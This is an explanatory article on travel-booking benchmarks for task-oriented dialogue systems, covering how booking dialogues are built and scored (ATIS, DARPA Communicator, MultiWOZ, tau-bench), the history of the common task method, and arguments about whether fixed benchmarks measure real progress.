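# Travel-booking benchmarks for dialogue systems: why they came to define progress and what their scores measure

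## How a booking dialogue works and how it is scored

A task-oriented dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person, by voice or in writing, to help them reach a definite goal such as booking a flight, reserving a table or changing a hotel stay. The outcome of such a conversation can be checked, for example by looking at whether the right seat is on the reservation. Researchers have relied heavily on this property since 1990, and many of the best-known tests of conversational systems have involved travel booking or something close to it.

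Researchers disagree about what the scores are worth. Some hold that a shared, fixed task is the right way to judge systems. Others think that teams soon learn to solve a fixed task without making their systems better at conversation, or that only people with goals of their own can judge a system. Weighing these views requires knowing how a booking dialogue works and what each score counts.

### Slots and the dialogue loop

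The usual design goes back to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, credit GUS with the pattern that industry followed for over thirty years. This pattern treats a request as a form, called a frame, with blanks, called slots. Each slot is one piece of information that the system must obtain before it can act. A frame for air travel has slots for the two cities and for the dates and times of departure and arrival, each with a question the system asks to fill it ("Where are you going?"). Because customers also want information back, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, separate informable slots, which a customer can use to narrow the search (area, price range), from requestable slots, which a customer can ask about (a hotel's phone number).

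The conversation runs as a loop: understand the request, update the record of what the customer wants, query a database, reply.

To understand a request, the system has to identify what kind of request it is and extract the slot values. *A Survey of Intent Classification and Slot-Filling Datasets for Task-Oriented Dialog* (Larson and Leach, 2022) uses the example "find me flights going to Orlando from Detroit on Friday". A list of city names would be enough to find both cities, but the system needs the words "going to" and "from" to tell the destination from the origin. A caller might also say "DTW", the airport code, which the system has to map to the same airport as "Detroit".

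Updating the record, or state tracking, means estimating the customer's goal from the whole conversation so far. Recognition errors make this hard. Williams, Henderson and colleagues give an example in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (2014). A restaurant service asks which part of town the caller wants, and the caller answers, "The north uh area." The software's top guess, with a score of 0.2, is North African food, and the correct reading gets 0.1. When the caller next asks for a cheap place in the north, a good tracker drops North African food and keeps north as the area.

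Once enough slots have values, the system queries the database and offers a result. Before that, it usually asks about an empty slot or confirms a value. An explicit confirmation ("Is that correct?") lets the caller fix a mistake with a plain "no", but it is slow and awkward. An implicit confirmation includes the value in the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" Designers often choose between the two based on the recogniser's confidence.

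Recent systems do all this with fewer components. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in which a single language model reads the conversation and chooses at each point whether to write to the customer or call a database function. The model still has to collect the same information.

Designers also choose who leads the dialogue. In the simplest systems the program asks and the caller answers. In a mixed-initiative dialogue either side may ask questions or change the direction, so a caller can fill three slots in one sentence or go back to an earlier leg of the trip. Allen, Byron and colleagues (2001) write in *Towards Conversational Human-Computer Interaction* that system-led questions make speech more predictable and so easier to recognise, but can take callers through topics that are irrelevant to them.

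DARPA Communicator was a US defence research programme on spoken dialogue. All nine systems in its June 2000 tests used some form of mixed initiative, in which both the caller and the system can direct the conversation, according to Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues in *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems*. Callers did not always take the lead when they could. *Evaluation Results for the Talk’n’Travel System* (Stallard, 2001) reports that one of the nine, built by BBN Technologies, at first opened with "How can I help you?" and got answers like "I want to plan a trip." After BBN changed the opening to "What trip would you like to take?", callers gave useful information 70% of the time. Even so, in a fifth of all sessions callers refused several flights in a row because they wanted one that met a requirement they had never stated.

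### How much of conversation booking covers

Allen and colleagues at the University of Rochester sorted the tasks suited to spoken dialogue into five levels of complexity. The simplest tasks, such as dialling a long-distance call by voice, need only a fixed script in which the system prompts and the user answers. The next level uses a single frame and covers questions about train arrivals and departures. Simple word patterns are often effective at this level, even when speech is misrecognised. A recogniser may turn "When does the Niagara Bullet leave Rochester?" into "Went up the Niagara Bullet to leave in Chester", and pattern matching will still recover the train and the fact that it is leaving.

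Travel booking is in the middle, at a level the group calls "sets of contexts". Each leg of the trip gets its own frame, and the hotel and the rental car may get theirs. The added difficulty is telling which frame the caller means, such as when someone booking the second leg wants to change a detail of the first.

For tasks ranked above booking, nobody can list the topics in advance. A kitchen design consultant has to build a plan with the user and negotiate over it. A disaster-relief assistant, at the top of the ranking, has to do the same while the situation changes. In the group's example, the user wants to send an ambulance from a certain town, and the system asks whether the user knows that construction has blocked the route.

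Even the top level is far from ordinary conversation. All five levels describe what the Rochester group calls practical dialogue, which is conversation aimed at getting something concrete done. The group's hypothesis is that practical dialogue takes much less competence than human conversation in general. The scale isn't based on measurements, and its makers had an interest in it because their own systems aimed at the top two levels. It is still a fair guide to what a booking test leaves out, though a booking test can reach somewhat higher than the scale suggests. In one airline task from Yao and colleagues, the agent must refuse to change a basic economy ticket and propose cancelling and rebooking instead, which involves some of the negotiation that Allen's group placed a level up.

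### One call from start to finish

The following call is invented but modeled on the Communicator tests. The caller's scenario is a fixed goal that the evaluators wrote: fly United from Boston to Denver on the morning of October 14 and return on the afternoon of October 23.

The system asks what trip the caller wants to take. The caller says, "I want to fly from Boston to Denver on October fourteenth." The recogniser outputs "a fly" instead of "to fly" but gets the rest right. The system fills the slots for origin, destination and outbound date, repeats their values and asks for a departure time.

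"In the morning on United," says the caller. The recogniser drops the last two words, so the time slot fills and the airline slot stays empty. The system asks for the day of return. "October twenty third in the afternoon," says the caller, giving the time before any question about it. The recogniser outputs "October twenty first in the afternoon." (Stallard mentions confusion between these same two dates.)

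The system queries the flight database and reads out a round trip that leaves on the morning of the 14th, returns on the afternoon of the 21st and happens to be on United. The caller is listening for the times and the airline, doesn't notice the date and says, "Yes that's fine." The system books the trip. The call has taken about a minute and a half.

### Four scores for the same call

Word error rate measures the speech recogniser alone:

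word error rate = (words inserted + words deleted + words substituted) ÷ words spoken

The caller spoke 25 words. The recogniser substituted two ("a" for "to", "first" for "third") and deleted two ("on" and "United"), so the word error rate is 4/25, or 16%. That is slightly better than the 2001 median of 17.3% per call, which Sanders and Le (2004) reported in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*. Inserted words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. In their example, "I want to recognize speech" is recognised as "I want to wreck a nice beach", which is four errors on five spoken words, or 80%.

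The measure counts every word equally. The mistaken "a" did no harm and the mistaken "first" spoiled the trip, yet each adds four points. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, notes that most researchers would like "Tuesday" to count for more than "of" but have struggled to agree on a metric that suits every application. Giving important words more weight may help less than expected, though. Sanders and Le of NIST, the US standards institute that ran the Communicator tests, tried it on the calls from 2000 and found that errors on keywords such as airlines and months predicted success no better than errors on all words. They suggest that callers notice a wrong city or date and try to correct it, which works only if the recogniser is accurate on words in general.

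Scoring by slots takes the understanding step into account. Precision is the share of the slots the system filled that are right. Recall is the share of the values the caller gave that the system captured correctly. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The caller gave seven values. The system filled six slots, five of them correctly, so precision is 5/6 (83%), recall is 5/7 (71%) and F1 is 77%. The wrong return date lowers F1 more than the missing airline does, because it lowers both precision and recall, while the missing airline lowers only recall. F1 doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so the score could have been the same if the recogniser had caught "United" and garbled "Denver" instead.

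Task completion is the share of conversations in which the customer reached the set goal, so each call is scored yes or no. After each Communicator call, the caller said whether they had been able to complete the entire task. In the call with the wrong return date, the caller would say yes, but an annotator who compared the log with the scenario would say no. Sanders and Le trusted annotators more, partly because annotators' verdicts agreed better with the other measures. Annotators still need a rule for such calls. In Stallard's analysis, 70.5% of the BBN system's calls completed the required scenario and another 11.5% completed a different one, so a booking with the wrong return date could count as a failure or be included in the 82% total.

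The last score is the caller's opinion. *DARPA Communicator* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) describes how callers in the 2001 tests rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5. The statements covered how easy it was to get the information, how easy the system was to understand, whether callers knew what they could say, whether the system behaved as expected and whether they would use it regularly. The score is the sum of the five ratings, so it ranges from 5 to 25. The Denver caller might give a total of 22, because the call was quick and pleasant and the caller doesn't yet know about the 21st.

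Suppose a second caller has the same scenario but a noisy line. The recogniser gets nearly half the words wrong, and the caller spends eight minutes correcting one slot after another before the system books the right trip.

| Measure | Quick call, wrong return date | Slow call, right trip |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 16% | 45% |
| F1, on the slots as they stand at the end | 77% | 100% |
| Task completed, according to an annotator | No | Yes |
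| Caller's opinion, from 5 to 25 | 22 | 9 |

The quick call scores better on word error rate and opinion, while the slow one scores better on slots and completion. These numbers are made up, but the measures are also only loosely related in real calls. In Stallard's data, the average word error rate was 18% for successful calls and 22% for failed ones, a small difference. The most common cause of failure, in 9 of 23 cases, was a city missing from the system's vocabulary, which stops a caller from booking a trip there however well the system recognises everything else.

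Three of the four scores also depend on an answer key that somebody has to prepare. Word error rate needs a human transcript, and F1 needs labelled slots. An annotator judging completion needs to know what the caller was supposed to want, which a fixed scenario specifies. When callers plan their own trips, often only they can tell whether the itinerary is right.

### The main tests since 1990

The best-known tests differ a good deal in how much of the loop they score.

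- ATIS, the Air Travel Information Service task (from June 1990), compared a system's answer to a single flight query with a reference answer from a database, and so, as Price (1990), in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, acknowledged, ignored any longer dialogue.
- DARPA Communicator (2000 and 2001) had paid callers plan whole trips by telephone, with nine systems in the first year and eight in the second.
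- The dialogue state tracking challenges (first three rounds, 2013 to 2014) scored the tracking step alone, on recorded calls about Pittsburgh buses and then about restaurants and other venues.
- MultiWOZ (2018) supplied about 10,000 typed conversations between people playing a tourist and a clerk, for training systems and testing them.
- τ-bench (2024) has a language model play the customer and a program check the final state of the database, and reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts.

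Later tests build on the τ-bench design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, as adding 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer with an agent, for tasks that range from search and booking to modification and cancellation.

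## The case for one shared task, and why it was air travel

Fixed tasks became standard in American speech research after the field lost much of its government funding and had to convince sponsors that new money would produce results. Defenders of such tasks still argue largely from that episode. They say that researchers who choose their own demonstrations tend to overstate what their systems can do, and that a common task with shared data and an outside scorer prevents this.

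### Pierce's letter and the loss of funding

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He had been lead author of the 1966 ALPAC report, a US government review of machine translation. That report all but ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), and the letter then hurt funding for speech technology too.

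Pierce's scientific argument was that people understand speech by knowing roughly what a conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by recognising each sound. Furui (2015), in an essay that reuses the title *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises one of Pierce's examples, in which a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English can't. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He accepted that machines could recognise small vocabularies from a few speakers with about 95% accuracy, but he saw no economic use for that, and he compared talking to a computer to steering a car with commands meant for a horse.

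He also attacked the researchers' conduct, writing that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." In his view the field had spent a great deal and established nothing basic or certain, because its trials were experiences rather than experiments. Shared tasks later addressed this criticism. A laboratory that picks its own vocabulary, speakers and examples can nearly always show a system working, so outsiders learn little from the demonstration.

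Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, kept funding a speech understanding programme until the mid-1970s, then funded no such work for about ten years. The letter can't fully explain DARPA's withdrawal, which came some years after it appeared.

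Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, partly blame the field's own habits. They write that during the artificial intelligence boom, researchers ended each round of funding by declaring the problems in their last proposal solved, then asked for money to attack harder ones. As a result, when Church was preparing a paper in 1988 on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), colleagues told him that the field had already solved tagging and every other problem in syntax. The audience still welcomed the paper, which Church says was because its method worked and could survive a credible test.

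### Funding on condition of measurement

Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by promising sponsors measured results. Church and Hestness believe no other kind of programme could have won US funding at the time.

The arrangement became known as the common task method. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, defines a common task by its formal quantitative metric, shared training data and open competition. Several teams work in parallel towards the same numerical goal, and at regular intervals a neutral body scores their systems by criteria it fixed in advance. The teams then meet at a workshop, where each has to explain what it changed and how much the change helped, so that the others can copy what worked. According to Cieri and colleagues, the workshop is also a chance to revise the goals, data and scoring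 rules before the next round.

Neither the sponsors nor the researchers liked the idea at first. Church and Hestness compare DARPA to an estate agent, with researchers as the sellers of technology and the defence department as the buyer. The buyers objected that "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." The sellers complained that constant testing was like being back in first grade.

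Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written a history of these programmes with Wayne, thinks the method won people over because it worked. According to Church and Hestness, he says funding could start because the design was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", a reply to Pierce in almost his own words. Funding could continue because sponsors could see the error rate falling each year.

Liberman also points to benefits that were harder to foresee. One is hill climbing, in which a team makes a small change, scores the system, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Groups without DARPA money also joined in, because taking part was valuable in itself. The abstract of a 2011 talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes the method as starting out as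 "an attempt to ensure against fraud", and suggests that its most important effects may have been to lower barriers to entry and speed up communication between scientists.

Shared data greatly lowered those barriers. In the early 1990s even the largest companies could hardly afford to record and transcribe all the speech they needed, and universities risked dropping out of the research. DARPA paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992 so that laboratories could pool recordings and use far more than any could have made alone.

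There was already some evidence that shared tests worked before anyone applied them to dialogue. For several years NIST had tested how well systems recognised sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary. Price (1990) credits those tests with large, documented improvements and with more sharing of methods and data. But a sentence read aloud has only one correct transcription, and it was an open question whether the same approach would suit a harder problem.

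One worry about hill climbing is that teams will raise their scores without improving their systems. Defenders can point to machine translation, where researchers adopted BLEU, a metric that compares a program's output with several human translations. In 2003 Franz Och proposed automatically tuning a translation system to get the best score. Church and Hestness say one would have expected this to produce bad translations that happened to score well, but in practice it "worked remarkably well". This supports the method, though only for one metric in one field. Church and Hestness also warn that evaluation can become "mindless metrics", and they cite Jack Godfrey's observation of a large gap between scores in academic competitions and performance on the tasks sponsors care about.

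Most of the evidence for the method comes from people who ran the programmes or built careers in them. The claim about funding is more secure, since DARPA stopped paying and then started again on these terms. It is harder to say how much of the technical progress was due to common tasks, because other things were changing at the same time. A summary by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), previewing Liberman and Wayne's history, also credits strong multiyear funding, larger data sets and rapidly growing computing power. No comparable country or agency ran the same research without common tasks, so there is no control.

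### Why the task was air travel

By 1990 DARPA wanted systems that could understand spontaneous requests, and the groups in its programme needed a subject they could all work on. They chose air travel, for which Price lists five advantages.

The first reason for choosing air travel was that a real database, the Official Airline Guide, was already in the public domain. Hundreds of thousands of people used it, so no team could be accused of inventing a toy database to suit its own program. Besides schedules and fares, the guide covered hotels, car rentals, ground transport and on-time rates.

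Because many people knew about air travel, researchers could collect speech from members of the public without first training them. AT&T, for example, later recruited speakers aged 29 to 77 through local civic organisations. Researchers could also show the finished system to possible users from other fields, who would understand at once what it was doing.

Price also expected the task to grow with the technology. The database at first held only a small part of the guide, covering eleven cities, and the organisers could add more as systems improved. Finally, she argued that much of the work would carry over to other subjects, because querying a database and solving a problem interactively are not unique to airlines.

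This last advantage is a prediction, and early data gave some reason to doubt it. Bates, Boisen and Makhoul, in *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems*, report that 23 of the 90 queries in the first test, in June 1990, were questions about what a code or abbreviation meant, because the database displayed entries such as "L" for lunch and "F" for first class. The recorded queries contained few examples of negation, complex conjunction or words like "every" and "most", all of which are frequent in queries to databases on other subjects. A system could therefore do well on ATIS with little practice on forms of language it would need to handle elsewhere.

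The format probably lasted mainly because a database supplies an answer that a program can check, a reason Price doesn't list. In speech recognition, the correct output is the words the person spoke. For understanding, as Bates and colleagues explain, it is hard to say what form the output should take, what the right output is for a given request, or how to compare a system's output with the right one. Researchers had no agreed way of writing down the meaning of a sentence, and one system might have an internal stage that another lacked.

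The DARPA groups avoided the problem by evaluating only what the system retrieved, not its internal stages. If it found the right flights, they assumed it had understood the question. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues write in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* that the groups expected this to be far easier than agreeing on a standard representation of meaning. τ-bench, in which a program checks the final state of a database, descends from the same idea. It can check actions such as cancellations as well as answers, but it still doesn't judge what the agent understood.

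Price had considered timing how long people took to complete a task. She thought it a poor way to compare systems that help people make decisions, because large differences in people's problem-solving skill could hide the differences between systems. She preferred automatic scoring partly because nobody can influence the results, even unwittingly, and partly because a program doesn't tire and can process far more data. In an October 1992 trial of human judging, any two people who rated the same system responses agreed about 90% of the time, but the judges needed 5 to 15 minutes for each travel problem.

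### How ATIS scored a query

The organisers first needed queries from people who believed they were talking to a computer, although no computer could yet do the job. They used two hidden human operators, known as wizards. Each volunteer received a travel problem, such as planning a business trip to four cities for a client who loves aeroplanes and wants to fly on different kinds. When the volunteer spoke, one wizard typed the words onto the screen. The other used a menu-driven tool to query the airline database and send back the result. The wizards had instructions not to be too clever. They could retrieve data or send one of a few stock replies, such as that the query needed reasoning beyond the system's capabilities.

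This produced data slowly, so in 1991 five laboratories agreed to share the work. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues describe the arrangement in *Multi-Site Data Collection for a Spoken Language Corpus*. Each laboratory was to record 2,200 utterances, a tenth of them on a common problem about fitting job interviews in two cities into three days. The laboratories shared file formats and transcription conventions but did not standardise how they collected the speech. SRI used its own automatic system with no wizard, AT&T's simulated system answered only by voice, and the wizard at BBN could let recognition errors through so that volunteers would learn to speak clearly. NIST set aside about a fifth of the recordings for tests and released the rest for training. By the end of 1992 the pool held about 14,000 utterances from 438 speakers.

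Annotators at SRI then put each query into one of three classes. Class A queries made sense by themselves, class D queries depended on earlier parts of the conversation, and class X queries had no reference answer that a program could use. A query could fall into class X because it was too vague, asked for something outside the database or broke off halfway.

| Class | Example | Training data (7,507 queries) | November 1992 test (1,002 queries) |
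|---|---|---|---|
| A: context-free | "Show me flights from Pittsburgh to Boston" | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| D: context-dependent | "Which of those are non-stop?" | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| X: unevaluable | "Tell me about Boston" | 24.0% | 32.7% |

The 1990 test used only class A queries, a restriction that would have left more than half of the later data unscored. The organisers added class D over the next two years, and from February 1992 systems received each volunteer's queries in order, with no indication of each query's class. The understanding scores still excluded class X.

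A question could be put in class X because of an earlier one. In one recorded session, a volunteer began to ask about classes of service on "U S seven thirty" and stopped before finishing the flight number. The next question, "are there meals on that flight", is clear to a person, but it also went into class X because it depended on the unfinished one.

The proportion of discarded queries also varied a lot between sites. In the November 1992 test, it was 17% for MIT's queries and 55.5% for AT&T's. AT&T's high figure is more likely due to the particular speakers chosen than to its voice-only system, because the test included just seven AT&T speakers, and only 23.6% of AT&T's queries in the training data were in class X. The published scores covered only the two thirds of the test queries that had a checkable answer.

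To judge whether an answer was right, the groups had to agree on what many ordinary words meant, such as whether a snack counts as a meal or whether a flight to Dallas that stops in Chicago is direct. Boisen and Bates, in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, call this one of the hardest parts of the work. The groups recorded their decisions in a document called the Principles of Interpretation. For example, they decided that a snack was a meal and that a flight "between" two cities was a flight from the first to the second.

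Many of these rules could have been different, but it mattered more that every team had them before the test. The document was still only about ten pages long after the annotators had applied it to some 10,000 utterances, and having the rules in writing made it possible for two new sites to join the November 1992 test. The rules also meant that a system got credit for learning ATIS conventions, some of which no traveller would know.

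To produce the reference answers, an annotator rephrased each class A or D query so that the menu-driven tool could turn it into a database query. A second annotator checked the work. Running the database query gave the minimal answer, the least information a correct response had to contain.

At first, a response only had to include the minimal answer. A system could therefore answer questions about the arrival time, the destination or the meal correctly by printing every detail of a flight whenever anyone mentioned it, without working out which one the person wanted. To prevent this, the organisers added a maximal answer, which a program derived from the minimal one and which contained everything that might reasonably accompany it. From February 1992, a response had to include the whole minimal answer and nothing beyond the maximal one.

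A program called the comparator matched each system's table against the reference. Systems arranged their columns differently and could add extra ones, so a correct table might not be identical to the reference. For example, if the question is what types of aircraft there are, the reference lists "jet" once, but a system that also prints the names of the aircraft will have one row for the Concorde and another for the Airbus. The comparator therefore tried every way of pairing the reference's columns with the system's, removed the unpaired columns and any duplicate rows, and checked whether the two tables then had the same set of rows.

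For example, one volunteer asked for flights from Pittsburgh to Boston on the morning of September 4. The minimal answer was three flight identifiers, and the maximal answer also allowed the airline, flight number, times, date, and city and airport names. In the log of a nearly identical request, the three flights leave at 7:10, 8:40 and 12:00.

A system that returned the three identifiers with departure times would be scored correct. If it added the meals, it would be scored wrong, because meals were not in the maximal answer. If it took "morning" to end just before noon, it would miss the 12:00 flight and also be scored wrong, with no partial credit for the other two flights.

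Mistakes could also go unnoticed. As Hirschman and colleagues point out, a system that misrecognized "Tuesday" as "Wednesday" would still get a correct score if all the flights ran daily. Questions with yes-or-no answers are especially easy to get right by luck.

**Adding up.** Each response was right, wrong or a special code meaning that the system declined to answer. The organisers thought that a wrong answer could do more harm than none, so they counted it twice:

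weighted error = % not answered + 2 × % answered wrongly

The score was 100 minus the weighted error. A system that answered nothing scored 0, and one that answered everything wrongly scored −100. Declining to answer a question added 1 point to the error, while answering with probability *p* of being right added 2(1 − *p*) points on average, so guessing raised the expected score only when *p* was above one half.

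A hypothetical test has 300 queries. Annotators put 100 in class X, which leaves 200 to score. One system answers nearly every query, while the other declines more often.

| | Bold system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) |
| Wrong | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) |
| No answer | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
| Weighted error | 5 + 2 × 15 = 35% | 20 + 2 × 5 = 30% |
| Score | 65 | 70 |

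The bold system gets more queries right but loses because of the double penalty. That penalty was a judgement about what users would mind, and later evidence suggested it was too high for at least one system. In an experiment that Hirschman and colleagues cite, people noticed the system's errors before their next query 90% of the time, and lost several turns when they didn't. The experimenters estimated from this that a wrong answer should count 1.25 times as much as no answer. With that weight, the bold system's error is 23.75% and the cautious system's is 26.25%, so the bold system wins. The two systems tie at a weight of 1.5.

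The difference between them might also be due to chance. Boisen and Bates estimated that with 145 queries and an error rate of 45%, two scores had to differ by more than 8 points to be significant. By the same rough formula, the 200 queries here would require a gap of nearly 7 points, but the gap is only 5. Real systems at the time had weighted error rates from 18% to 55%, so the test could easily distinguish the best from the worst, but not systems with similar scores.

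Even the 8 points may be too low, because the formula treats every query as an independent trial, and queries from the same speaker tend to succeed or fail together. In the February 1991 test, BBN's system answered 75% of the typed queries correctly for one speaker and 10% for another. Hundreds of queries from a few dozen speakers therefore provide less information than the same number of independent queries would.

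These problems do not invalidate the common task method. The organisers published their rules, let teams dispute reference answers after each test, and changed the scoring when they found a fault. Outsiders have no such opportunity with a private demonstration. The organisers also recorded the limits of the scoring scheme, including that it counted any question from the system as a wrong answer.

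### What a booking score could say about other conversations

A fair score for flight enquiries is useful to an airline, but it matters to dialogue research in general only if Price's prediction that the work would carry over is right. James Allen's group at Rochester gave the clearest explanation of why it might be right, in *An architecture for a generic dialogue shell* (Allen, Byron and colleagues, 2001). They wanted to justify building one system that could be adapted to many tasks, not to defend ATIS or any other test. They based their plan on two hypotheses.

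The practical dialogue hypothesis, which also underlies the group's scale of tasks, is that conversation aimed at getting something done takes much less competence than human conversation in general. The domain-independence hypothesis is that, within practical dialogue, most of the complexity in interpreting language and managing the conversation is "independent of the task being performed". The group argues that if both are true, developers should be able to build a generic dialogue system once and adapt it to a new job by describing that job's subject matter and tasks.

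The group's work on evacuation planning includes an example of what they mean by complexity that doesn't depend on the task. A user and a system have agreed to move people by truck from a town called Abyss to another called Delta. The user then asks, "Can we use a helicopter to get the people from Abyss?" Most likely this means replacing the truck. If the user instead names Barnacle, a town nobody has mentioned, the question introduces a new goal. If the user names Delta, it adds a step to the existing plan. Each version could be a request or only a question about what is feasible, which makes six readings in all.

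Booking poses the same problem and requires much the same reasoning. A caller who has settled on a flight from Boston to Denver and asks "Can I fly from Chicago?" may want to change the departure city, add a stop or start planning a different trip. To choose between these readings, the system has to compare the question with the plan so far.

Allen and colleagues designed their system, TRIPS, around this similarity. It treats what people say as operations on four kinds of thing: objectives, solutions, resources and situations. In an evacuation, the objective is to get everyone off the island and the resources include trucks. In a booking, the objective would be to reach Denver by a certain day and the resources would be flights and money. A separate model of each task defines what counts as an objective or a resource.

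The group says its grammar needed little change from one application to the next, apart from new vocabulary and some general forms that had not come up before. In a test of an earlier system, undergraduates who had seen only a short video used it to plan train routes, and more than 90% of the sessions succeeded. That result is encouraging for the practical dialogue hypothesis, but the task was simple and the group was testing its own work. The test also provides little evidence of domain independence, because it involved only one task. The group's experience with the grammar is more relevant, but it is the designers' own report of how much they had to change. Direct tests, in which a system learns one task and attempts another, came later.

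Suppose both hypotheses are true. The first makes practical dialogue a reachable goal even if nobody has solved human conversation, so a rising score could reflect real progress on it. The second implies that most of what makes booking difficult also makes other practical tasks difficult, so a team that reduced its booking errors would mostly be reducing errors its system would also make on other tasks.

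Invented figures make the second step clearer. Suppose 80% of a booking system's errors come from difficulties common to all practical dialogue, and 20% from peculiarities of air travel. A team that halves the common errors cuts total errors on the booking test by 40%, and a hotel or medical-appointment system with the same mix of errors would improve as much by using the same methods. If the proportions were reversed, a team that halved the errors peculiar to air travel would also cut the booking total by 40%, but its methods would not help the other systems. Both teams would report the same gain, and nobody could tell from the booking scores whose gain would carry over.

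The hypotheses do not support claims about ordinary conversation. If practical dialogue is much simpler than ordinary conversation, success at booking is weak evidence that a system can handle the latter. ATIS also tested only part of practical dialogue. It tested whether systems could interpret a query, sometimes in context, but hardly tested whether they could manage a conversation, which is half of what the domain-independence hypothesis is about.

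The argument also assumes that a system which does well on one task has solved the difficulties that task shares with others, but Allen's group did not supply that premise. A system can get past a shared difficulty with a trick that works in only one domain. In an example from the group's paper, a user of its emergency system asks "What vehicles are available?" about an injured woman, and the system has to work out that only ambulances are relevant. If the talk turns to a broken power line, "vehicles" should mean repair trucks. A program built only for medical calls could have "vehicles means ambulances" written into it. It would answer the first question as well as a system that had reasoned from context, and get the same score.

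## The case against a fixed task, and the case for users with goals of their own

Some critics of fixed tasks think that teams competing on one test for years build shortcuts like the ambulance rule into their systems, and that a rising score eventually shows mostly how well the teams know the test. Other critics doubt that any written test would be adequate, because volunteers reading from a scenario don't actually want the trip they are trying to book.

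### How the ATIS rules shaped what laboratories built

ATIS accepted only database answers as correct, so any question from the system counted as a wrong answer. If the recogniser couldn't tell whether a traveller had said "Boston" or "Austin", the most sensible response was to ask, as a human clerk would, but asking had the worst expected score. It incurred a penalty of 2, the same as false information, while declining to answer incurred 1 and picking one of the two cities at random incurred 1 on average.

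The traveller's reply earned no credit either if it made sense only as a response to the system's question, because annotators put such replies among the queries that had no reference answer. Hirschman and colleagues thought that many practical applications would need mixed initiative, but admitted that their own evaluation "actively discourages" experiments with it.

Recorded queries also distorted the evaluation, because each system was tested on what a volunteer had said to a different system during data collection. If that other system had made a mistake, the volunteer might have repeated the query several times or tried to correct the error, and the system under test then had to deal with complaints about a mistake it hadn't made. Response time didn't count. Price had also expected trouble with words outside a system's vocabulary, and thought that handling them properly would probably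 take an interactive system, which the common evaluation couldn't score.

By early 1993, several laboratories' demonstration systems had begun to differ from the ones they entered in the tests, partly because a system for people to use had different requirements from one that produced reference answers. In the October 1992 trial of human judging, volunteers used five systems directly, and the organisers had hoped to compare the judges' scores with the automatic ones. They had to drop the comparison because several laboratories no longer had a system that could both interact with a volunteer and produce answers in the form the scoring program needed.

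This is good evidence that scoring rules influence research, since it comes from the people who ran the tests and had no reason to exaggerate the problem. It doesn't show how much harm that influence did. In the October trial, judges could mark a system's question as appropriate, and the laboratories still built interactive systems, though maintaining two systems leaves less time for each.

Evaluation was also meant to direct research. Hirschman lists this among the reasons to evaluate in *Session 3*, an overview for a 1994 workshop on language technology, and partly credits the success of the US programme to common tests that focused attention on particular problems. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, writes that when every team must interpret the same ambiguous data, the contest becomes "a sort of gambling game", which rewards statistical methods. He regards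 that as a success because it helped machine learning flourish.

A shared test can also steer research in the wrong direction. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites computer chess, which in the 1960s led researchers to concentrate on searching deeply through possible moves, because that won games, and to neglect other problems and approaches. Both sides can accept that a shared test concentrates effort, but they disagree about how often its rules reward the right thing. The ATIS rules penalised systems for asking the customer a question.

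### How a fixed task becomes a closed problem

Price was sure that developers could eventually make a system handle any finite set of test sentences. The usual protection is to test on sentences the developers have never seen, as NIST did. This prevents memorisation, but teams can still learn the test's patterns, because the new sentences come from the same source as the old ones. In the early ATIS tests, the new sentences concerned the same eleven cities, came from volunteers with similar travel problems, and followed the same rules about what counts as a meal.

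Church and Hestness compare this to students asking what will be on the exam. Developers commonly assume that training and test data come from the same population. Church and Hestness call this assumption natural but unfair, because a system's eventual users will talk about things that nobody had recorded when the developers trained it. They see it as a big reason for the gap that Godfrey observed between competitions and sponsors' tasks.

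In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe how methods can become fitted to a fixed task even when nobody cheats. Researchers try many methods and keep the ones that raise the score. After enough rounds, the remaining methods are the ones that suit that particular test, even if no team has looked at the test items.

The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems written by other researchers. The reviewers think the likely cause is contamination, meaning that test items or close variants of them were in the training data, although the closed-problem argument also predicts lower scores. Contamination is a simpler fault than a closed task, and evaluators can fix it by writing new items.

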